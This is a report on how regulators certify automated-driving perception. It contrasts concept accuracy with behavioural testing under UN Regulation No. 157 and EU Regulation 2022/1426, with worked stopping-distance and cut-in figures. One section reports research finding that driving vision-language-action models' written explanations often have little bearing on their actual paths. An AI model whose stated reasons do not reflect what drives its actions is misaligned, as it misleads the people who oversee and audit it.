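# Whether regulators should certify automated-driving perception by the accuracy of its intermediate concepts

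## How an automated vehicle perceives, and what a certificate could test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, without a human driving. Waymo's blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026. Authorities that allow such vehicles on public roads need grounds for trusting them. They can observe how the vehicle behaves in traffic, and they can also check what the system detects around it, such as whether it recognizes a cyclist ahead or a red light at the right moment. These two checks can give different results, because a vehicle can stop in the right place while its internal description of the scene is wrong.

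*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, divides the driving task into subtasks such as steering, braking, planning manoeuvres and monitoring the surroundings. It uses one term, "object and event detection and response", for both detecting and classifying objects and responding to them, although a vehicle can fail at either.

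### One cyclist, two designs

Suppose a cyclist starts to cross the road 30 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points that gives her shape and position. Cameras supply colour and meaning, such as whether the light above the junction is green or what a sign says. Radar measures how fast she is moving, and it keeps working in rain or fog that obscures a camera's view. The industry has argued for years about whether cameras alone are enough. Waymo maintains that they are not, and uses all three sensors.

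The perception module turns these data into a description of the scene, here a cyclist at a particular position, moving left at a particular speed. Software then predicts where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses the description and the prediction to choose a path and speed, in this case a gentle stop short of her line of travel, and the control software converts that choice into brake pressure and steering angle. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats this modular pipeline as the conventional design, in which engineers develop detection, prediction and planning as separate components.

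Some vehicles have a backup layer that checks or overrides the planner's choice. A simple rule-based version could use time to collision. For a crossing road user, the EU regulation calculates this as the car's distance from the person's line of movement divided by the car's speed, so 30 metres at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. The backup layer would brake if this time fell below a set threshold and the planner had not braked. Production designs are more elaborate. Waymo runs a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, although it builds that layer partly with AI. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end driving model with a parallel "classical safety stack". The CLA has driver assistance, not an ADS, because its human driver stays responsible. Someone watching from outside may be unable to tell whether the planner chose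 a stop or the backup layer forced it.

An end-to-end model handles the same scene with one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path, which here slows before the crossing point. Engineers train the network on recorded driving, on rewards in simulation, or on both. It computes the path through a great many intermediate numbers that nobody has labelled. Some pattern among them may correspond to the cyclist, or to something that often accompanied cyclists in the training data, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and the path alone will not show which.

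Many designs fall between these two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose parts exchange learned embeddings (long lists of numbers without assigned meanings) but which also produces explicit objects, their attributes and road elements. The company keeps these explicit items partly so that software can check the system's output while the car drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that judgement. Even if it is set aside, a person or a program can compare an explicit "cyclist" entry with the street, and an end-to-end model may not contain such an entry.

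### Concepts, and where to read them

A concept, here, is a named fact about the scene that a person can check, such as "cyclist ahead" or "light is red". Concept accuracy is how often a system's concepts match the true scene, regardless of how the vehicle acts. A miss is a relevant object or event that the system fails to register. A system can have high concept accuracy and still miss every instance of something important. If a cyclist is ahead in 100 of 10,000 camera frames, a system that never registers cyclists is right about "cyclist ahead" in 99% of frames. The EU's 2022 regulation already lists "false/missed detection" among the sources of hazard that can arise even when no part has broken.

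In a modular system, the obvious place to read a concept is the perception module's output, a list of objects. An examiner compares this list with human labels for the same scene and counts the disagreements.

Engineers can also build concepts into the planner, in a layer where particular values stand for named concepts and the driving decision has to pass through them. This arrangement is related to what researchers call a concept bottleneck. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes one such network from the robotaxi developer Motional and MIT, with concepts such as "Close to Cyclist" shown on a display in the car.

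Finally, some systems produce a written explanation, which is the easiest type of intermediate concept for a layperson to read. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and text and produces written reasoning and a driving path. For the crossing cyclist, it might write that the car is slowing because a cyclist is entering the road, then output the path.

High accuracy at one of these places does not guarantee high accuracy at the others, because each is at a different stage between sensor and brake. The perception module may list a cyclist correctly while the planner ignores that entry. In a test that Tomov reports, Motional's car detected a cyclist and stopped for her, although its experimental planner was not using her in its decisions. A planner that receives embeddings as well as a list of objects could also respond to a cyclist who is missing from the list.

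The most direct experiments have tested written explanations. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) kept the camera images fixed, altered the text that a model had generated, and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase and expressed the rest as a share of the movement caused by blanking the cameras (the camera effect). In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, edits that changed the stated driving decision moved the path by about 3% of the camera effect on average, while deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved it by about 16%. The presence of text therefore mattered more to these models' driving than its content. In a third model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the content had more influence, between 14% and 19% of the camera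 effect.

When the text was left unchanged, AutoVLA's path ended on the side the text indicated in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155. The measure is crude because a car that moves slightly right on a road bending left still ends up on the left, which may explain some of Alpamayo's mismatches. AutoVLA's result is more useful to a regulator. Its text nearly always agreed with its path, yet rewriting the text barely changed the path, so agreement in ordinary driving is weak evidence that the stated reason produced the action.

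A model's text can also describe the scene correctly and still be a poor guide to the driving. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had named as its reason, the new text correctly stopped mentioning the object, but the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre the text described. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a compatible result from training. Removing the written reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply.

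*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in street scenes affected the car's motion and what would change if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Across models, the accuracy of the answers showed no statistical correlation with the accuracy of the models' driving paths. With so few models, only a strong correlation could have been detected, so a weak one may still exist. But a regulator could not have used these scores to rank the models' driving.

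### Right and wrong perception, right and wrong action

Perception and action can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases. In the table below, the cyclist crosses in front of the car at a junction with a traffic light.

| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception right** | The system registers the cyclist, and the car brakes and lets her pass. | The system registers the cyclist, but the planner tries to pass ahead of her through too small a gap. |
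| **Perception wrong** | **Hidden misperception:** the system misses the cyclist, but the car stops anyway because the light is red. | The system misses the cyclist, the light is green, and the car drives into her path. |

A behavioural test measures only what the vehicle does in a traffic scenario, so it can separate the columns of this table but not the rows. A test of concept accuracy separates only the rows, so it would pass the car that squeezes through too small a gap. The two cases in the bottom row differ only in the colour of the light, and the same car would pass a behavioural test at red and fail it at green. Behavioural testing can therefore expose a hidden misperception, but only if somebody thinks of a scenario in which it makes the car behave wrongly. Much of the disagreement about certification is about how far a finite set of scenarios can be trusted to expose these errors.

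A car's row also depends on where the examiner reads the concept. Motional's car belongs in the top row if the examiner reads the output of its perception module, and in the bottom row if the examiner reads the concepts inside its planner.

Some errors in concepts do no harm. Chembu and colleagues sort the things visible in a scene by their effect on the car. A green light that lets the car proceed is "active". A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is "dormant" because she does not constrain the car now but could within half a second by taking a single step. A car parked well out of the way is a "distractor". A score that counts every error equally does not distinguish mistaking a parked van for a parked truck, which will rarely matter, from failing to register the waiting pedestrian, which changes the car's behaviour only once she steps out.

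### How authorities decide

Under type approval, a manufacturer may sell a vehicle type only after an authority certifies that it meets the relevant legal and technical requirements. The EU framework regulation on motor vehicles (European Union, 2024) covers approval of whole vehicles and of single systems and components. In principle, an authority could approve a perception module by itself if legislation set requirements for one.

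The United States uses self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply with federal safety standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards. NHTSA (2020) describes the standards as a minimum threshold of performance and regards their test procedures as instructions for its own compliance checks. Its other duties include investigations and recalls (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Under this system, regulators may first learn of a perception fault after a crash or a complaint.

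Either kind of authority has to know the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which engineers have designed its ADS. One robotaxi's ODD might include dry city streets at up to 50 km/h and exclude snow. The ODD also determines which concepts matter, since a vehicle that never leaves a motorway rarely needs the concept "tram ahead".

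A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the claim might be that the car will not hit crossing cyclists within its ODD. The argument would be that the system detects them early enough to stop, and the evidence would include detection results, braking trials and simulation. New United Nations rules on ADS are based on safety cases. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and that an authority reviews the case. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service than on fixed pass/fail tests.

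### Three positions on what to certify

A regulator could set a pass mark for perception, either a minimum accuracy or a maximum miss rate on named concepts, and refuse to certify any system that fell short, however well it drove. The main reason to do so is that a system can misperceive something and still pass a behavioural test, then act wrongly as soon as the circumstance that masked the error changes.

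The manufacturer could instead present perception evidence in a safety case, proposing its own measures and limits, and the authority would judge whether they support the claim of safety. The main reason for this approach is that the harm from a missed detection depends on the vehicle's speed, its backup layer and its operational design domain (ODD), so no single figure suits every system.

The certificate could instead rest on behavioural tests alone, and the authority would leave the system's internal workings to its maker. The main reason to do this is that a vehicle harms road users through its behaviour, and behavioural tests apply equally to modular systems and to end-to-end models that have no perception module to examine.

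The positions overlap in practice. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from the Technical University of Braunschweig and four German companies, including Mercedes-Benz and the truck maker MAN, starts from the vehicle's behaviour, whatever the technology. In its example, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles. The hazard is a car that stays in its lane at too high a speed to stop in time, and analysts can establish that before they know whether a sensor, a trained model or an incomplete specification is to blame. They then use the hazard to derive a requirement for perception: the training data must contain labelled areas where a pedestrian could be out of sight. The paper finds no established way to get from the safety of the whole vehicle to performance figures for its components. Without one, a regulator who required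 a system to detect 99% of cyclists could not say how many collisions this would prevent, and a manufacturer who put the same figure into a safety case would have to show how it relates to the safety of its own vehicle.

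## UN Regulation No. 157: a detection range declared by the maker and checked by test

Detection distance is the perception performance figure that is easiest to relate to the safety of the whole vehicle, because anyone can calculate the distance a car needs to stop, and its sensors have to reach at least that far. UN Regulation No. 157 already makes this a condition of approval.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the type approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without input from the driver. The driver has to take over on request. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. A revision in force since January 2023 raised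 the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h.

### Declaring a range and verifying it

Under the regulation, the manufacturer "shall declare the forward detection range", and the value must be "at least 46 metres" if the system's top speed is 60 km/h. A technical service, which carries out tests for the approval authority, must then verify on a track that the sensing system detects a road user at a distance "equal or greater than the declared value". Approval depends on this check as well as on the driving tests, so an authority should refuse a car that stops for every obstacle but has a shorter detection range than its maker declared.

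In the test, the car approaches a pedestrian dummy and a motorcycle target, each placed in the car's lane and at the outer edge of the neighbouring lanes. The dummy has jointed limbs and must resemble a person to the type of sensor under test.

The United Nations text defines detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target" and "generate a control signal", allowing for wear over the vehicle's life, so a faint lidar return is not enough. But the instructions for the range test do not specify which signal counts as a detection. In a modular system, the tester could look for a new entry in the perception module's list of objects. With an end-to-end model, the first change in the planned path might be the only available evidence of detection, in which case the test would measure behaviour rather than perception.

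The declared range to the sides must cover the full width of the adjacent lane on each side, and the tester checks this with a motorcycle approaching from each side. A system that can change lanes must also detect vehicles up to 9 metres to the side of the car's centreline and have a declared range to the rear.

The regulation sets no minimum length for that rearward range. A system that detects nothing behind it must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the limit of its range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. It may make an ordinary lane change only if the assumed vehicle would not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least as far back as the automated car travels in one second. A car doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 km/h therefore needs a rearward range of about 81 metres to change lanes. A system with a shorter range can still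 gain approval, but it will have fewer chances to change lanes.

Turn-signal detection is the closest the regulation comes to testing a concept in the sense used here. A maker may declare an area within which the system can detect whether another vehicle's turn signal is on. The tester places a vehicle at a random position inside that area and switches on its turn signal. The minimum test does not measure how often the system reports that a turn signal is on when it is off. Outside the declared area, the presence of another vehicle generally rules out a lane change, unless its movement clearly poses no conflict.

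### The stopping distance behind the number

A car braking at a constant deceleration *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and 5 m/s², this is about 28 metres. That leaves about 18 of the 46 metres, which the car covers in 1.1 seconds. In that time, the car must finish any remaining detection, choose a response and build up brake pressure. If the tester applies the definition strictly, recognition is already complete when the 1.1 seconds begin.

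For higher top speeds, the regulation gives a table of minimum ranges based on a stated deceleration of 5 m/s². The first two columns below reproduce that table, and the others apply the same calculation to each row.

| Top speed (km/h) | Minimum forward range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Distance left (m) | Time left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 28 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 50 | 38 | 12 | 0.6 |
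| 80 | 60 | 49 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 75 | 63 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 77 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 110 | 93 | 17 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 130 | 111 | 19 | 0.6 |
| 130 | 150 | 130 | 20 | 0.5 |

The time left drops by almost half between 60 and 70 km/h and then stays near half a second, probably because the 46-metre figure is older than the rest of the table. The earliest wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses* contains only that figure, with no deceleration specified. The original figure may have assumed gentler braking, since braking at 3.7 m/s² after a half-second delay would also take 46 metres, but this is only a guess from the numbers.

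The half-second delay before braking is short but consistent with the regulation's formula for vehicles that cut in ahead, which allows 0.35 seconds and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². The 5 m/s² in the table is also well below what most cars can achieve on a dry road. It is the regulation's threshold for an imminent collision risk, so a car that detects a stationary obstacle at the minimum range should be able to stop without an emergency manoeuvre.

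Because of this reserve, the range test can reveal a fault that a braking test would not. Suppose a maker declares 150 metres for a top speed of 130 km/h, but the system detects a stationary motorcycle at only 100 metres. With good tyres on dry asphalt, the car can brake at about 9 m/s² and stop in 72 metres. It would have about three-quarters of a second to spare and would pass the regulation's motorcycle braking test. On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s², the same car would hit the motorcycle at more than 60 km/h. The system has a hidden misperception between 150 and 100 metres, which the range test exposes even if no one has thought of wet roads.

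The range requirement also stays numerical at speeds where the requirement to avoid pedestrians becomes vague. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision" with people crossing. The minimum detection range keeps rising with speed, and the tester still checks it with a pedestrian dummy.

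### What the range test omits

The test does not score classification, so a system could detect the dummy at the right distance but label it a traffic post without penalty. On the road, that mistake could give the planner a wrong prediction, because a person, unlike a post, may step sideways into the lane.

The test also does not produce a miss rate. The definition includes the word "reliably" but no percentage, and the range test specifies no number of runs. If the system detected the target in ten out of ten identical runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The vehicle also checks itself continuously, which adds some assurance. The United Nations text gives the example of checking, after each start, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared distance. This could catch a dirty or misaligned sensor, but it cannot count the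 objects the system missed.

The minimum range test does not require clutter around the target either. Some of the driving tests are harder in this respect. In one, the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stationary car, motorcycle or pedestrian, and in another, several obstacles block the lane in succession. These tests check whether the car avoids a collision but do not specify when it must detect the obstacle.

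The range test does not penalize false detections, so a system that reported obstacles everywhere could pass it. A separate driving test partly addresses this by requiring that the car not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. But a system that mistook the manhole cover for an obstacle and braked at 4 m/s² would still pass.

The authority assesses performance in bad weather mostly from documents. The track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to operate. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority in an audit that the car remains under safe control, for instance by slowing down or handing control back to the driver when visibility falls. The manufacturer must also provide evidence that ageing will not reduce the sensors' range below the minimum.

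The audit also covers the provision most directly about misperception: "A single perception malfunction without failure should not induce hazardous event." Such a malfunction occurs when the system gets the scene wrong although no part has broken. The manufacturer explains its design strategies and demonstrates their safety to the technical service, but the provision sets no limit on how often such errors may occur. Most of the assurance about perception therefore comes from the manufacturer's argument rather than from measurement, even though the regulation includes a numerical test of sensing.

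### The argument over higher speeds

Delegations began negotiating detection range after Germany proposed in 2020 to raise the speed limit to 130 km/h. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) record support from eleven delegations, including China, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Switzerland opposed the increase as counterproductive because it was revising its traffic rules assuming a limit of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal, citing the UN's agreed priorities for work on automation.

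France raised a more technical concern in February 2021. It favoured the amendments but noted that the negotiating group had not discussed decelerations or tyre performance. Owners replace tyres, sometimes with winter tyres, and the French expert wanted the group to treat the resulting variation as a safety risk. The group's work on range and braking was then closely linked, as the list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* shows. Sweden commented on forward detection range in March, the associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a paper on feasible decelerations in July, and a new proposal on range followed in September. One draft that Law Insider reproduces has a table for higher speeds with only the 60 km/h row filled in.

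The French concern applies to any pass mark for perception derived from stopping distance, because the mark also depends on an assumption about tyres and brakes. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, a car needs 217 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so a detection range of 150 metres is far too short. By September 2021, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the group was pairing the ranges with strategies for adapting speed when braking or detection deteriorates. The adopted text requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit its actual range and braking, and the technical service has to approve the method. With 150 metres of range, 3 m/s² of braking and a delay of half a second, the safe speed would be about 100 km/h.

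The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for such rules, adopted the higher limit in June 2022. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the four supplements that followed cover other matters, such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and restrictions on lane changes.

### Two neighbouring rules

*UN Regulation No. 166* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) also includes tests of detection, but it is meant to help a human driver notice pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users close to the front and sides of a car or van that is about to move off. A manufacturer can comply with mirrors, cameras or a detection system that alerts the driver by sound, light or vibration. A separate annex sets out the test methods for detection systems.

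Its test object is a plain cylinder, 1 metre high and 30 centimetres across. This is suitable because the system only has to alert the driver that something is there, and the driver can look to see what it is. An automated lane keeping system cannot rely on the driver to identify the object, because the driver may not be watching the road. It therefore makes sense for Regulation No. 157 to use a dummy that resembles a person. The choice of object also affects which systems pass. An ultrasonic sensor may respond to a cylinder as readily as to a child, but a camera system trained to recognize people could fail to respond to the cylinder and still work well in traffic.

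UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. According to the regulation, some requirements are easier to verify from a system's design than from its performance. This is true of sensor coverage. Drawings and specifications can show that a rear-facing radar reaches across the neighbouring lane, but not how far away a system that uses a trained model will recognize a motorcycle. That distance depends on the training as well as the hardware, so somebody has to measure it.

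Such measurement is manageable on a motorway, where a few targets and one distance cover much of the danger. City driving involves many more kinds of objects and events, and the rules written for it, EU Regulation 2022/1426 and the new UN Regulation No. 185, rely mainly on how the system behaves in scenarios and on a safety case.

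## EU Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation No. 185: behaviour in scenarios and a safety case

EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to vehicles that drive without a human driver. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, such as robotaxis and shuttles, as well as cars that park themselves. The European Commission adopted the regulation in August 2022, and the version in force since 24 March 2026 includes one set of amendments, mostly about parking.

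On perception, the EU regulation mainly requires the system to "detect and respond appropriately to objects and events" that matter for driving within its ODD. Examples are cars, cyclists, wheelchair users, lost cargo, road works, police officers, emergency vehicles and traffic signs. The regulation sets no detection distance, accuracy or miss rate for anything on this list, whereas Regulation No. 157 requires a detection distance of at least 46 metres. The system must also recognize the conditions that limit its ODD, such as rain, fog, poor light and missing lane markings, and bring the car to a safe stop when it reaches those limits.

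The 2026 amendments tie detection even more closely to response. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) redefines a "tactical function" as the capability to perceive the surroundings and to plan, decide on and carry out manoeuvres. Legally, a single function can now include the perception module, the planner and the brakes.

An authority could still legally test detection alone, because the regulation allows it to check any of the performance requirements with its own tests, and detection is one of them. But the regulation does not require or describe such a test.

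### Where perception enters the assessment

The compliance assessment has five parts. Part 1 sets out traffic scenarios. Part 2 covers the manufacturer's safety concept, which serves as a safety case, and an audit of how the company manages safety. Part 3 lists tests that the authority must conduct or witness. Part 4 covers the credibility of simulations, and Part 5 covers reports on vehicles in service.

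Misperception comes up mainly in Part 2, under operational safety, which the European Commission defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any fault in the system. The Commission's first example of such a hazard is false or missed detection. A risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The manufacturer's hazard analysis must therefore cover "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment". The manufacturer must show that the car remains safe enough despite such errors, but does not have to give a separate figure for how often they occur. A system that often missed cyclists could comply if the manufacturer showed convincingly that a backup layer would brake for them.

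The authority examines this argument through spot checks. Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, say it judges whether the manufacturer's evidence is correct and complete. It assesses how robust the tests are and how well they cover the relevant scenarios, samples the results and runs some tests itself. The manufacturer keeps the hazard analysis but must let the authority inspect it, for instance at the manufacturer's engineering offices. If the analysis contains miss rates, the authority can see them during the inspection, but the template for the results attached to the certificate has no entry for perception.

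The manufacturer must also supply a system diagram showing perception, decision-making and the signals between units. An examiner could use this diagram to locate the list of objects in a modular system, but for an end-to-end model it might show a single box between the cameras and the planned path.

One of the Part 2 tests comes close to examining the link between perception and planning. The tester imitates a fault in one unit by injecting output signals, then watches how the car reacts. Doing this to a perception module, for example by deleting a cyclist from its list of objects, would show whether the rest of the system can cope with a miss, but not how often the module misses cyclists when no fault is injected.

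A simulator can bypass perception by giving the planner an already identified object, such as "cyclist at 30 metres", or it can generate artificial camera and lidar signals for the perception module to interpret. However many kilometres are simulated, only the second method provides evidence about perception, and only to the extent that the artificial signals resemble real ones. Part 4 requires the manufacturer to justify how faithful its models need to be and how closely they agree with physical tests. The authority may not substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on the expertise of the simulation team, and simulation cannot replace the physical tests in Part 3.

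### The time allowed for a cut-in

The rule on road users who cut in is where the EU regulation comes closest to a number for perception. Suppose an automated car is travelling 60 km/h faster than a van that moves into its lane. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment when the van is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane, is above this limit:

*TTC* = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

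Here *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the car's maximum deceleration, *ρ* is the time the car needs to start emergency braking, and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the European Commission sets *β* at 6 m/s², *ρ* at 0.1 seconds and *τ* at 0.3 seconds.

Braking away a speed difference of *v* takes *v*/*β* seconds. The gap closes at half the original rate on average during that time, so the first term is half as long, *v*/(2*β*). The last term treats brakes that build up steadily as if they came on at full force halfway through the build-up, which is accurate to about 2 centimetres with the values above. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the three terms are 1.39, 0.10 and 0.15 seconds, which add up to 1.64 seconds. The van is then about 27 metres ahead.

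If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, the regulation assumes gentler braking of 2.4 m/s² and a build-up time of 0.12 seconds. The table gives the regulation's limits for both types of vehicle, with the corresponding gaps added.

| Speed difference (km/h) | Limit, ordinary vehicle (s) | Gap (m) | Limit, standing or unbelted passengers (s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
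| 20 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 1.32 | 7.3 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 7.9 | 1.90 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 1.18 | 13.1 | 2.47 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 19.5 | 3.05 | 42.4 |
| 60 | 1.64 | 27.3 | 3.63 | 60.5 |

The formula implies how much time the system has for perception. The limit applies only if the van was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. With the 0.1 seconds for initiating the braking, the system has 0.82 seconds to detect the van, recognize that it is moving sideways into the lane and decide to brake. If the system notices the van only once it is in the lane, it has just the 0.1 seconds, enough for a single frame from a sensor that delivers ten per second.

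A test at exactly the limit would expose slow perception in a car that brakes as the formula assumes. If the system reacted 0.3 seconds late at a speed difference of 60 km/h, the car would hit the van at a relative speed of about 28 km/h. In a gentler test, with a time to collision of 2 seconds, the same car would miss the van by about a metre, and the delay would go unnoticed.

Good brakes can hide the delay even at the limit, just as they can hide a short detection range in Regulation No. 157's braking tests. A car that can decelerate at 8 m/s² needs only 1.29 seconds, so it could react a third of a second late and still pass. The test records whether there was a collision, so a manufacturer can divide the available time among perception, planning and braking as it likes.

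At up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. Under the same braking assumptions, a car travelling at 60 km/h must start responding 1.64 seconds before it would reach the crossing point if it is to stop in time. The cyclist is then almost 7 metres to the side of the collision point, and the pedestrian is 2.3 metres from it and may still be on the kerb. The system therefore has to detect the pedestrian or cyclist, and predict that they will cross, before they are in the car's way. If a parked vehicle hides the person at first, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

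No comparable time can be derived from the regulation for most of the other objects and events on the EU's list. For example, it does not specify how soon a system must recognize a police officer's hand signal or a temporary speed limit. A manufacturer may depart from the cut-in values if it documents its own measures and assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

### What the driving tests can expose

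The Part 3 tests assess behaviour, but some of them remove circumstances that would otherwise hide a misperception. For example, a car that cannot recognise a red light may still stop correctly behind another car that has stopped for it. The European Commission requires testers to run the traffic-light scenarios both with and without a vehicle ahead, and without one the car has to respond to the light itself.

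In the speed-limit tests, a car could take a different shortcut by looking up the limit on its map instead of reading the permanent sign. The list also includes temporary road works marked with signs and cones, which are less likely to be on the map. If a car handles the permanent signs well and the temporary ones badly, the examiner would have reason to suspect that it is not reading signs.

In another test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, including with other objects present, such as a ball or a shopping bag. These objects make the scene more realistic, but they also give the car another reason to stop. A car that brakes for the ball without detecting the pedestrian would pass that run. It would probably fail a run without the ball, so the set of tests reveals more than any single test.

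The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position, and it can add scenarios from the car's ODD. It must also check some scenarios critical for detection, such as an "object difficult to detect". The manufacturer must demonstrate "adequate robustness" of the perception systems against faulty sensor data and bad weather. This is one of the few sentences in the regulation about perception alone, and it gives no measure of adequacy, so two authorities could reasonably set very different standards.

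### One death in ten million hours

For the safety of the whole vehicle, the European Commission gives an indicative criterion in a footnote to the regulation: 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation for introducing automated vehicles to the market. It derives the figure from EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these also rule out unreasonable risk.

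The criterion amounts to one death in ten million hours, which is hard to confirm by driving. Even with no deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion. Most of these vehicles still gain approval under the EU's small-series scheme, which allows 1,500 registrations of a type per year. A fleet of that size, with each vehicle driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years. If Waymo's robotaxis averaged 20 miles per hour, their 200 million miles would come to ten million hours, a third of the hours needed. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from scenarios, simulation and component tests before its vehicles enter service.

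Converting the criterion into a miss rate also requires knowing how often a miss is fatal, and the regulation provides no method for estimating this. If one in 10,000 missed cyclists led to a death and nothing else did, the system could miss one cyclist every 1,000 hours. If only one miss in a million were fatal, it could miss one every ten hours.

### The list of events to record

After a crash, an investigator would want to know whether the system had registered the person it hit. The recording requirements in the EU regulation do not guarantee an answer. The European Commission lists 17 occurrences that the system must record:

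- activation and deactivation of the system;
- requests to and from a remote operator;
- the start and end of emergency operation;
- a detected collision, and a trigger of the vehicle's event data recorder;
- the start of a stopping manoeuvre to minimize risk, and the safe stop at its end;
- failures of the driving system or the vehicle;
- the start, end and abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing.

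None of these is a perceived object. Each entry comes with a date, position, time, software version and, "as appropriate", a reason. The reason for an emergency stop might mention a cyclist, but the regulation does not prescribe what the reason must contain. If the system missed the cyclist and hit her, the record could show a collision without showing what the perception module reported beforehand. The timestamps are accurate only to within one second, so they could not show whether a system had kept to the 0.82 seconds available before a cut-in.

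A manufacturer may keep much more detailed logs for its own use, and must have processes for analysing incidents. But an authority could not count hidden misperceptions from the mandatory record alone. If the car drove past a cyclist safely without detecting her, none of the listed events would occur.

### A declared object size for automated parking

The 2026 amendments add a requirement similar to the declared detection range in Regulation No. 157. For a car that parks itself, the manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer also declares a safety distance and a maximum speed of no more than 30 km/h.

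Testers then place this object around the stationary car, which must not start. They also place it on the car's path in up to eight kinds of position, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop each time and continue once they remove the object. The ramp positions are useful because the slope changes what the sensors can see, so a system that detects a child on level ground might miss one just over the crest.

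This makes a perception limit a condition of approval, but the tester still checks it by watching the car. A car that stopped because it mistook the child for a pillar would pass. That may be enough in a car park, where stopping is nearly always the right response to anything in the way. The definition does not set a minimum size, so the value of the test depends on whether the authority challenges a manufacturer that declares too large an object.

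The amendments also replace the cut-in and crossing limits for these cars with a simpler rule that the car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. This is realistic at walking pace, when a car can stop within a metre or two, but would be harder to justify at 60 km/h, when someone can step out too close for any car to stop in time.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and its global twin

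UN Regulation No. 185 takes a similar approach to automated driving but isn't restricted to certain uses, as the EU regulation is. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it at a session on 22–26 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) dates the adoption of the regulation's counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to 24 June.

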